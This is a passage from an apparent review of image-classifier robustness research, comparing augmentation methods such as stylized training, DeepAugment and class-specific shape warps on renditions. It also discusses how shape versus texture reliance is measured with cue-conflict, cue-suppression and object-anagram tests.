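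Comparing DeepAugment and SIN on corruptions suggests that painted styles may help specifically with renditions. In Mintun and colleagues' tests, DeepAugment's error was 5.8 points lower than SIN's on ImageNet-C and 4.8 points lower on the dissimilar corruptions. On ImageNet-R it was only 0.7 points lower. If both methods worked only by making the network tolerate unusual images, DeepAugment should have kept more of its lead. This is weak evidence, since the networks in the two studies followed different training schedules and corruptions may not be a fair measure of general tolerance.

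An overall score on ImageNet-R could also hide the effect of resemblance, because painted styles might help most with paintings and DeepAugment with toys, leaving the averages about equal. Results on PACS suggest such a pattern, since pretraining on SIN helped more with art and random convolutions helped more with sketches. Similarly, with generated images, a classifier trained on photographs lost about 5 points when the prompts no longer named the test domain.

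A more decisive experiment would train identical networks on equal numbers of restyled photographs, with one network's styles taken from paintings, another's from other photographs and a third's from random textures, and then score each network separately on each medium in ImageNet-R. If resemblance matters, painted styles should have their largest advantage on paintings and little or none on origami and plush toys. If only breadth matters, the most varied styles should do best on every medium, whether or not they come from art.

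## Shifts that changing texture does not cover

Style transfer, random filters and DeepAugment mostly preserve a photographed object's outline, whereas artists bend, simplify and omit contours. If augmentation works by covering missing variation, changing texture should help little with these changes in contour. A network that recognised global shape as people do should still cope with many of them.

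### Bending the contours

Liu, Yang and Hall (2022), in *Geometric and Textural Augmentation for Domain Gap Reduction*, deformed shapes as well as changing texture. They argued that texture style doesn't depend on an object's class, since artists can paint any object in watercolour, but that the way artists distort shape does. For example, a caricaturist's changes to a face would make no sense on a guitar. They therefore built a separate distribution of deformations for each class.

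They started with an existing network that compares two images and computes a warp field, which gives the distance and direction to move each point in the first image so that its object lines up with the one in the second. They applied it to pairs of training images of the same class, such as two giraffes, whether the images were photographs, paintings or drawings. They then treated each warp field as a long list of numbers *w* and fitted a normal distribution to the fields of each class *k*:

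*w* ~ 𝒩(μₖ, Σₖ)

Here μₖ is the average warp and Σₖ is the covariance matrix, which records how the movements of different points are related. During training, the method draws a new warp from the distribution for the image's class.

The covariance matrix keeps the warps coherent. Suppose, for example, that the warps between three pairs of giraffes raise the head by 10, 20 and 30 pixels and the middle of the neck by 5, 10 and 15. The middle of the neck always moves half as far as the head, so a random warp that raises the head by 26 pixels raises the middle of the neck by 13. If the method drew the two movements independently, the neck could fold or tear.

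After the warp, Liu and colleagues changed the texture with random style embeddings, much as Jackson and colleagues had, but took the distribution of styles from the training images instead of paintings. They applied each step with probability 0.5. The table gives accuracy on each PACS domain after training on the other three.

| Network | Added variation | Art (%) | Cartoons (%) | Sketches (%) | Photos (%) | Average (%) |
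|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 77.4 | 76.0 | 68.6 | 96.1 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Warps | 82.7 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 96.0 | 83.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Textures | 86.3 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Both | 87.0 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 96.7 | 86.6 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 83.0 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 97.7 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Warps | 87.5 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 98.0 | 85.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 89.2 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 97.8 | 88.1 |
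| ResNet-50 | Both | 90.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 98.1 | 89.2 |

Warps alone raised average accuracy by more than 3 points, about half as much as textures alone. A warped photograph of a dog still has ordinary fur, so unfamiliar texture can't be the only thing that makes renditions difficult.

But adding warps to textures brought only another 0.5 points for ResNet-18 and 1.1 for ResNet-50. The 0.5-point gain could easily come from the choice of settings. When Liu and colleagues varied the probability of warping between 0.1 and 0.9, ResNet-18 trained with warps alone scored from 71.7% to 75.3% on sketches.

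Adding warps to textures helped least on cartoons, by about 0.3 points for either network, even though cartoonists exaggerate proportions more than most artists. This may be because a smooth warp can stretch a line but can't remove it or turn a paw into a circle. Another possible reason is that none of the warps came from cartoons when cartoons were the test domain.

Some of the warps in this experiment came from real paintings and drawings, so the method wasn't limited to the shapes found in photographs. Liu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on photographs alone, where the warps could reflect only differences between photographs, such as pose. With warps and textures together, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 69.4% on art, from 25.4% to 38.7% on cartoons and from 30.2% to 39.1% on sketches. SagNet, an earlier method that reduces a network's reliance on style without deforming objects, reached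 69.8%, 35.1% and 40.7%. The warps may explain the 3.6-point advantage over SagNet on cartoons, but the two methods differ in other ways.

The benefit of warping also depended on the objects. On OfficeHome, adding warping to texture changes raised average accuracy by only 0.15 points, which Liu and colleagues attributed to bottles and pens varying less in shape than giraffes and dogs. On a benchmark of four collections of digits, whose shapes vary a great deal, it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.6%. This fits the coverage explanation, since warping helped more where shapes varied more.

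### Which renditions benefit most

In the PACS experiments, changing texture alone raised accuracy most on sketches, by 12.9 points with ResNet-18 and 9.5 with ResNet-50. Art gained more than cartoons with ResNet-18 (9.0 points against 4.1) but less with ResNet-50 (6.2 against 8.5). Accuracy on photographs barely changed, as it was already above 96%.

These networks had trained on other real renditions. ImageNet-R can't readily be used to compare how networks trained only on ImageNet handle different media, because it doesn't record which images are paintings and which are toys. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) used DomainNet instead, matching 164 of its classes to 463 ImageNet classes. For example, any of ImageNet's 39 kinds of bird counts as correct for a picture of a bird. The table gives the error rates of an ordinary ResNet-50 and of one trained with DeepAugment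 and AugMix.

| Domain | Ordinary training (%) | DeepAugment and AugMix (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 40.1 | 39.2 | 0.9 |
| Paintings | 65.1 | 58.7 | 6.4 |
| Clip art | 76.0 | 68.4 | 7.6 |
| Sketches | 82.0 | 75.2 | 6.8 |
| Infographics | 89.6 | 88.1 | 1.5 |
| Quick drawings | 99.2 | 98.2 | 1.0 |

Augmentation reduced the error on paintings, clip art and sketches by similar amounts, but hardly helped with infographics or quick drawings. An infographic often surrounds an object with text and charts, and changing the texture of photographs does little to prepare a network for that.

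A ResNet-50's most common wrong answers included "comic book" for clip art and paintings, "website" for infographics and "envelope" for sketches. ImageNet has classes for a few kinds of printed matter, so the network had learned to associate some features of drawings with those classes. Augmentation may help partly by weakening this association, since it trains the network on dogs and buses with the flat colours or strange surfaces that it would otherwise associate with comic books. This doesn't require the network to get any better at recognising a dog's outline.

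*Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions* (2023) used text prompts to edit photographs into several domains. Every classifier did worst on drawings. Training a ResNet-50 with style transfer helped more on drawings than on any other domain, but AugMix did better than style transfer in every domain. These edited drawings probably keep more of the original contours than a person's drawing would, so they mainly test how well a network handles unfamiliar surfaces.

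### Quick drawings

The quick drawings in DomainNet come from players of the game *Quick, Draw!* (*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, 2021), whereas the other five domains come from image searches. The quick drawings consist of simple lines with almost no texture, and their contours are often crude or incomplete.

Li and colleagues found that images from a diffusion model raised accuracy on quick drawings from 0.8% to at most 5.1%, a much smaller gain than on sketches. They suggested that quick drawings are too different from anything the model can generate. The prompts may also have contributed, because they asked for "a quickdraw image" of each object, and "quickdraw" is a less common description than "sketch" or "painting".

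A weak generator can't be the whole explanation, because quick drawings are also difficult for networks trained on real renditions. In *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (2023), networks trained on five DomainNet domains and tested on the sixth reached 63.0% on clip art and 52.0% on sketches, but only 13.9% on quick drawings. The paper's augmentation method didn't raise the quick-drawing score, with two versions reaching 13.5% and 13.9%. The networks tested on quick drawings had trained on real sketches and clip art, which contain many simplified contours, and still did poorly.

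*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of domains. The models failed on quick drawings of some classes even when the training data contained quick drawings of the other classes and several other kinds of rendition of every class. The paper attributes such failures to a lack of shared features. If a quick drawing of a dog has little in common with a painted or photographed dog, the network processes them largely separately and can't apply what it has learned about one to the other.

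The same models did better with sketches, but still benefited from training on sketches of the tested classes. Their accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on natural images, 30.1% after adding the other DomainNet domains, and 44.3% when the training data also included those sketches. The four other kinds of rendition surely varied the textures enough, so a model that recognised objects by global shape should have gained less from sketches of the tested classes.

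Adding sketches of some DomainNet classes even reduced accuracy on the rest slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to assign any sketch to one of the classes they had seen sketched. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. The models were apparently using the look of a sketch to predict its class, much as the ResNet-50 did when it labelled sketches "envelope".

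Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recognised scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. A network that had learned to recognise global shape as people do should therefore score much higher on quick drawings than the 1.8% accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. This result counts against the strong form of the shape explanation, but less against a weaker form, in which augmentation teaches a network the contours typical of photographs. Some quick drawings may be hard for people too, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well people do on the same images.

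The coverage explanation predicts this failure more directly than the shape explanation does. But the failure also limits what "broad coverage" can mean, because training on a very wide range of textures did not prepare the network for a wide range of outlines.

### Storefronts and clothing

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested augmentation on two collections of photographs in which texture changes little. One of them, StreetView StoreFronts, has pictures of 20 kinds of business, such as bakeries, banks and pharmacies. Its training set contains 200,000 images taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each further test set changes only the year, the camera or the country.

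DeepFashion Remixed has pictures of 13 types of garment, such as skirts and long-sleeved dresses. The training images show garments at medium size, partly hidden, and from the side or back. Eight further test sets each change the size, the amount hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. An image can contain several garments, so the score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the network ranks images containing a garment above images without it.

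The table's first two columns give error rates for storefronts (lower is better), and the last two give mAP for clothing (higher is better).

| Training | Storefronts, North America (error, %) | Storefronts, France (error, %) | Clothing, ordinary (mAP) | Clothing, shifted (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 56.7 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 59.3 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 59.1 | 79.7 | 56.3 |
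| AugMix | 26.6 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 57.3 |

The error on French storefronts was about twice as high as on North American ones with every kind of training. Style transfer and DeepAugment made the networks slightly worse in both France and North America, by similar amounts. Changing the year or the camera had little effect on any of the networks.

Hendrycks and colleagues noted that French storefronts have visibly different architecture and designs. They suggested that augmentation may have failed because it mainly reduces texture bias, or because existing augmentations are not varied enough to cover differences in architecture. The first reason is compatible with the shape explanation and the second is a version of the coverage explanation, so the result doesn't favour either. Recognising shapes might not help much here, because a pharmacy has no characteristic outline. The network may depend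 more on signs and window displays, which also differ between countries.

On clothing, all three augmentations raised the average score on shifted images by 1.2 to 2.2 points, but they raised the score on ordinary images slightly more, so the gap between the two grew from 22.5 points to just over 23. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that accuracy on shifted images mostly followed accuracy on ordinary images.

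Clothing is a better test of shape than storefronts, since short-sleeved and long-sleeved dresses differ in outline, not fabric. Style transfer raised the score for garments that nobody was wearing from 50.5 to 58.4, but lowered the score for small garments from 39.4 to 37.6. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which doesn't alter textures, raised the first score more, to 63.0, so the gain from style transfer isn't clear evidence of better use of shape. A network could also learn the usual outlines of garments and still fail when a new viewpoint or an arm across a dress changes the visible outline.

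These augmentations also failed to help with objects generated by a diffusion model. *ImageNet-D* (2024) introduced a test set of such objects, part of which varies their backgrounds. A baseline network reached 10.2% accuracy, compared with 8.8% after training on SIN, 8.8% with AugMix and 9.4% with DeepAugment. All three had reduced errors on ImageNet-C, and AugMix and DeepAugment had also slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet itself, so a general loss of accuracy doesn't explain their lower scores here.

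## Measuring whether a network uses shape

A network can fail on quick drawings or clothing for reasons unrelated to shape, so those results give only indirect evidence about the cues it uses. Geirhos and colleagues devised a more direct test, in which each image has the shape of one class and the texture of another. Most of the shape-bias scores quoted so far come from this cue-conflict experiment.

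### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. The textures for animals were close-ups of skin or fur, and those for bottles showed many bottles side by side. Four standard networks classified all of these source images correctly.

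Geirhos and colleagues used the slow, iterative form of style transfer to make five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 images in total. Only 1,200 of these count towards the score, because the shape and texture come from the same category in the other 80.

Ten people classified the images. Each trial began with a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and a noise pattern for another 200. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but only 200 fits the stated length of a trial.) The noise limits further processing in the visual system, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

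When people named either the shape class or the texture class, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of people, told to ignore the shapes and name the textures, still showed a substantial bias towards shape.

### What the score leaves out

If a network labels a cat with elephant skin "bottle", its answer gives no sign of which cue it preferred. The shape-bias score ignores such answers because counting them against shape would confuse preference with difficulty. But this means that two very different networks can have the same score, as in this invented example:

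| Network | Shape class | Texture class | Another class | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 240 | 240 | 75% |
| B | 90 | 30 | 1,080 | 75% |

Network A recognises the shape in 60% of the 1,200 images and network B in 7.5%.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and let them answer with any ImageNet label. On average, the networks named the shape class for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture class for 21%. Restricting the answers to a preselected set of classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%. The shape-bias scores calculated from these averages are 16% and 40%, so the choice of permitted labels alone can more than double the score.

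People also struggle with some of the images. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify either the shape or the texture, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People's strong preference for shape may therefore be partly due to their being unable to identify some textures after style transfer.

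Another problem is that a higher score could come from better use of local shape. Kim and colleagues found that, across classes, accuracy on the shapes in cue-conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not with accuracy on silhouettes. Edge drawings contain inner details such as eyes and wheel rims, while silhouettes contain only the outline.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which has 6,000 images in 20 classes and scores shape and texture separately. Convolutional networks recognise these images much more often, with average accuracies of 46% for shape and 63% for texture. Kim and colleagues argue for the benchmark on the grounds that it consistently detects the effects of training methods intended to strengthen shape use. That argument assumes these methods do strengthen shape use, which is the point in dispute.

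### Testing stylized networks on stylized images

Cue-conflict images are made by style transfer, as are the training images in Stylized-ImageNet. Some of the rise in shape score from 22% to 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet may therefore reflect coverage. Unlike ordinary training, this training also rewarded the answer that the test counts as shape, because each image was labeled by its photograph rather than by the painting that supplied its style.

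As a precaution, Geirhos and colleagues made the test images with iterative style transfer instead of AdaIN, but this answers only part of the worry. The iterative method adjusts the pixels directly, so a network that had merely learned to cope with the quirks of AdaIN's decoder should gain little on the test. However, both methods put an unrelated texture over object and background alike, so a network could still gain from having seen images altered in this way during training.

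Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's score to 62.2% without stylized images, so familiarity with such images can't be the only way to get a high score. The score also depends heavily on how much texture the test images contain, so it can rise without any change to the network. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background, using a version of the score that corrects for accuracy on shapes. Scores rose consistently, and ordinary networks gained about as much from the cleaner backgrounds as stylized training had added on the standard images.

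### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

- The texture cue also carries colour and local shape. An image with the texture of chairs, for example, may contain recognisable pieces of chair.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from the whole image, so the texture class has an unfair advantage.
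- The icons that participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

The results with cleaner backgrounds support the second objection. The third objection applies only to the comparison with people, not to whether stylized training changes a network.

Burgert and colleagues proposed removing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. They selected 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. They suppressed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the patches, and used a 6 × 6 grid to suppress local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping most edges. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

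Twenty people took the same test with the same 200-millisecond exposure. They chose from written class names instead of icons and saw only one version of each photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | Global shape suppressed (%) | Local shape suppressed (%) | Texture suppressed (%) | Colour suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
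| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

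The two percentages are hard to compare, though, because the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling left only 18% of the shape. A filter that removed four fifths of the texture might have lowered the network's accuracy much more.

Texture also matters more when the classes are narrower. Fur may help distinguish two dog breeds even if it isn't needed to recognise a dog. Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after 6 × 6 shuffling. By this measure, local shape was still the more important cue for 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which are mostly pattern and, as expected, lost unusually little accuracy from shuffling.

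### Local and global shape

In an image 224 pixels wide, a patch from the 3 × 3 grid is about 75 pixels across, large enough to hold a dog's head or a car's wheel. A patch from the 6 × 6 grid is only about 37 pixels across, so the grid cuts through such parts. The basic ResNet-50 classified images fairly well when the parts were in the wrong places, but badly when the parts were cut up.

If that is how these networks work, the contrast between shape and texture is too coarse for judging what augmentation teaches. Style transfer removes a dog's fur but keeps its ears, eyes, paws and outline. A network trained on stylized photographs could raise its shape-bias score by relying more on ears and paws, without learning anything about the outline. It might then recognise a charcoal drawing of a dog by an ear but fail on a crude sketch of a few strokes.

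Burgert and colleagues disagree with Geirhos and colleagues partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a wall of bottles as a texture, while acknowledging that each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count the contour of one bottle as local shape. A network that responds to small bottle-shaped patches is therefore biased towards texture by the first definition and reliant on local shape by the second. Neither description implies that the network recognises whole objects by their outlines.

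Suppression measures whether a viewer can do without a cue, which leaves open whether the viewer uses that cue when it is available. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after 3 × 3 shuffling, presumably because one intact head is enough to identify a dog, but they may still use an outline when they can see one. Likewise, the ResNet-50's 83% doesn't prove that it ignores global shape.

Suppression also shares a weakness with the cue-conflict test, because altered images are less familiar to some networks than to others. Modern training raised the ResNet-50's retained accuracy after 6 × 6 shuffling from 28% to 62%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that stronger augmentation encouraged the network to use a broader range of features, but they acknowledge that some common augmentations resemble the alterations in their test. Cutout, for example, blanks out part of a training photograph, which is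 somewhat similar to patch shuffling. The improvement may therefore be partly due to coverage.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied directly to Burgert and colleagues. They argued that a loss of accuracy reflects both how much a network relies on a cue and how much useful information the alteration destroys. To estimate the second, they described each image with fixed measurements of detail at several scales and positions, then calculated how well these measurements separate the 16 categories:

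*J* = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the share of this separation that an alteration removes:

SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(original)

Suppose *J* is 2.0 for the original photographs and 1.2 after a certain amount of blur. The SDI is then 0.4. If some amount of geometric distortion also reduces *J* to 1.2, the two alterations do the same estimated damage, so it is fairer to compare how much accuracy a network keeps under each.

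Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This result reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion and suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

The reversal depends on more than the matching, because Jiang and colleagues also changed both alterations. Gaussian blur weakens edges as well as texture, and in Burgert and colleagues' measurements it preserved less shape than the bilateral filter did. Grid distortion, unlike shuffling, keeps the parts of an object connected and in roughly the right order. If bending an image disturbs the SDI's measurements more than it disturbs a viewer's ability to recognise the object, matching by SDI will pair a damaging blur with a fairly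 harmless distortion. The result is a strong reason not to compare unmatched alterations, but weaker evidence that networks generally rely on texture.

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) treats the cue-conflict and suppression tests as complementary. The first shows which cue a network follows when cues conflict, and the second shows how much its recognition depends on a cue. The researchers trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness and so captures mainly edges. The ResNet-34 then had a higher shape-bias score than an ordinary one, and its accuracy fell more sharply as the researchers shuffled smaller patches of the image. The agreement between the tests makes it more likely that the network relies on shape, though shuffling small patches disrupts both local and global shape.

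### Rearranging the parts of an object

A test of global shape has to rearrange an object's parts without changing the parts themselves. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes early experiments of this kind on silhouettes that networks had already classified correctly. In one, the researchers scrambled the parts but kept many of the local edges. In another, they kept the global shape and altered the local contours. They concluded in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that networks can use short stretches of contour and the relations between them, but show no sensitivity to how these fit together as a whole.

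In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) tested the same idea with animal silhouettes. According to Doshi and colleagues, Baker and Elder cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the pieces. The resulting "Frankenstein" animal keeps nearly all of its original local contours, but their overall arrangement is wrong. This should make the animal harder to recognise for a viewer who relies on the arrangement but have little effect on one who relies on local contours. Baker and Elder concluded that deep networks lack people's sensitivity to arrangement.

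Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette changes little, and that a plain black shape can hide subtle differences in arrangement. They developed a test that uses more detailed pictures called object anagrams. Each anagram consists of 16 square patches that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A diffusion model generates the patches by predicting the noise twice at every step, once for each arrangement and its prompt. It combines the two predictions, so the patches gradually come to suit both animals.

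The configural shape score is the share of anagrams for which a network classifies both animals correctly. A network that uses only which patches are present, not their positions, must give both pictures the same label, so it scores zero. Random guessing among nine animals gets both pictures right in 1 of 81 cases, or about 1.2%.

| Network | Configural shape score (%) |
|---|---|
| BagNets, with patches of 9 to 33 pixels | 1.4 to 5.5 |
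| ResNet-50 | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 77.8 |

The BagNets' low scores are a useful control because they show that a network limited to small image regions can't get the answer from the new edges where patches meet.

Networks trained on stylized images had much higher shape-bias scores than networks trained on ordinary images, but Doshi and colleagues found little or no improvement in their configural shape scores. Maps of the image regions that most influenced a stylized ResNet-50 also showed that it often relied on small, richly textured fragments of the object. Doshi and colleagues note that this agrees with *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), which defines global shape as the overall configuration of an object's local parts. These results suggest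 that stylized training mostly makes networks less dependent on texture, or better at using local shape, without teaching them much about how parts fit together.

Coverage can also affect results on the anagrams. Doshi and colleagues prompted the diffusion model for paintings of animals in black paint on a grey background, which are unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs. Networks trained on large web collections were probably trained on many paintings, and this may account for some of their lead. Familiarity also makes the result for stylized training more informative, because a network trained on photographs repainted in the styles of real paintings should have had some advantage from familiarity alone, yet it gained little or nothing.

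The test also has only 72 anagrams, so each one is worth 1.4 points and the ResNet-50's score of 16.7% represents 12 of them. The test could miss a slight improvement in the use of arrangement from stylized training, but an improvement comparable to the rise in the shape-bias score would have been obvious.

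## Experiments that separate shape use from the augmentation that produced it

Training on stylized photographs exposes a network to new textures and raises its shape-bias score, so a gain in accuracy could come from either change. Several researchers have tried to separate the two by increasing shape use without adding styles, or by adding styles while keeping shape use low.

### Edge maps instead of styles

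In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether shape use explains why stylized training helps with corrupted photographs. They used about 26,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. A neural network trained to detect edges turned each photograph into a black-and-white contour map, without texture or colour. They trained a ResNet-18 on these maps for 75 epochs, then on maps and photographs together for another 75. They trained a second network on the same schedule, with stylized photographs in place of the maps.

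They also introduced style randomization, which disturbs photographs inside the network. It works like AdaIN, but replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel *X* with random values instead of a painting's:

*X̂* = σ̂ · (*X* − μ) / σ + μ̂

The new standard deviation σ̂ lies between 0.1 and 1, and the new mean μ̂ between −1 and 1. With σ̂ = 0.5 and μ̂ = −0.2, the values 2 and 6 from the earlier AdaIN example become −0.7 and 0.3. The values keep their order because σ̂ is always positive, unlike in Nuriel and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt with random statistics.

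Style randomization raised the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 86 for a network trained on photographs, and from 155 to 193 for one trained on edge maps. The increase was smaller for a network trained on stylized photographs, from 144 to 156.

Mummadi and colleagues then combined edge maps with stylization. They stylized the edge maps, trained on edge maps before stylized photographs, and blended stylized edge maps with the original photographs in equal parts. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape-bias score, and the average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

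| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

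All of these networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so general accuracy doesn't explain the differences.

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points, which would be unexpected if shape use made networks robust. Training on edge maps before stylized photographs also produced more shape answers than stylized photographs alone, but accuracy was 6 points lower. The blended images produced fewer shape answers than stylized photographs and slightly higher accuracy. Robustness was therefore high when the training images varied in style but still looked somewhat like photographs. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that style variation causes the robustness and that increased shape bias is only a by-product.

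They found similar results with a ResNet-50, a DenseNet121, a MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 with batch normalization. In all four, edge maps at least nearly doubled the number of shape answers, while accuracy on corrupted images fell by 0.5 to 7 points. The benefit didn't depend on art, since styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as paintings.

Part of the argument depends on how shape bias is measured. Mummadi and colleagues counted shape answers on only 100 images, and by that count edge maps produced more shape bias than stylized photographs. By the usual score, stylized photographs produced more, at 94% compared with 75% for edge maps. Cutting images into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffling the patches hurt the edge-map network more, which supports the count. By either measure, training on edge maps increased shape use over training on ordinary photographs without improving robustness,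 and the blended images gave the best robustness with less shape use than stylized photographs.

Shape use might still help with renditions even if it does not help against noise. The edge-map network may have learned to use clean contours, which noise and blur damage. Sketches have little texture, but their contours are intact. Mummadi and colleagues left this question open.

They did test their networks on edge maps of new photographs, which look more like line drawings than noisy photographs do. The ordinary ResNet-18 classified 18.5% correctly and the stylized one 48.6%, although neither had trained on edge maps. This large gain on images without texture fits both the shape explanation and the broad coverage explanation. The maps keep the exact contours of photographs, which makes them easier to classify than drawings by people.

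Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that ordinary networks already have some of the features that stylized training appears to teach. They froze all the convolution weights of a network trained on photographs, then used stylized images to adjust only the scales and shifts in its normalization layers. Accuracy on stylized images rose from 42% to 68%, and the number of cue-conflict images classified by shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The same adjustment on blurred images raised accuracy on blur from 43% to 77%. They inferred that networks trained on photographs do learn shape features but give them little weight. Stylized training may therefore work partly by changing how much a network uses features it would have learned anyway.

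### Comparing 39 augmentations

A broader comparison included some test images closer to renditions. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a separate ResNet-50 with each of 39 augmentations on 100 ImageNet classes. They tested the networks on 17 altered datasets: five style datasets (sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized images and cue-conflict images) and twelve noise datasets, with degradations such as noise and blur.

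Networks with higher shape-bias scores usually did better on the style group and worse on the noise group. Golpayegani and colleagues concluded that raising shape bias does not reliably improve robustness in general. For renditions, though, the style-group result seems to support the shape explanation.

Some of that correlation arises because the same cue-conflict images count towards both the shape-bias score and accuracy on the style group. If an augmentation turns 100 texture answers into shape answers, both numbers rise, even if the network recognises no more sketches than before. The stylized images create a similar problem, because augmentations that change texture make them more familiar to the network.

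A correlation between the shape score and accuracy on sketches alone would fit both explanations, because an augmentation that makes texture less predictive could raise the score and separately make sketches more familiar. The losses on noisy images also fit both, because noise obscures contours and looks unlike a change of colour or style.

Some of the gains did not involve texture. Shifting the training photographs sideways raised accuracy from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style group, from 43.0% to 46.8% on the noise group and from 89.1% to 92.2% on ordinary photographs. The baseline had no augmentation and half as many training images, so much of this improvement probably reflects a better network overall.

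*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (Gavrikov, 2024) compared several biases and reached a similar conclusion. None could explain generalization by itself, and most of the correlations reported in earlier work had many outliers.

### Fine-tuning brings back the preference for texture

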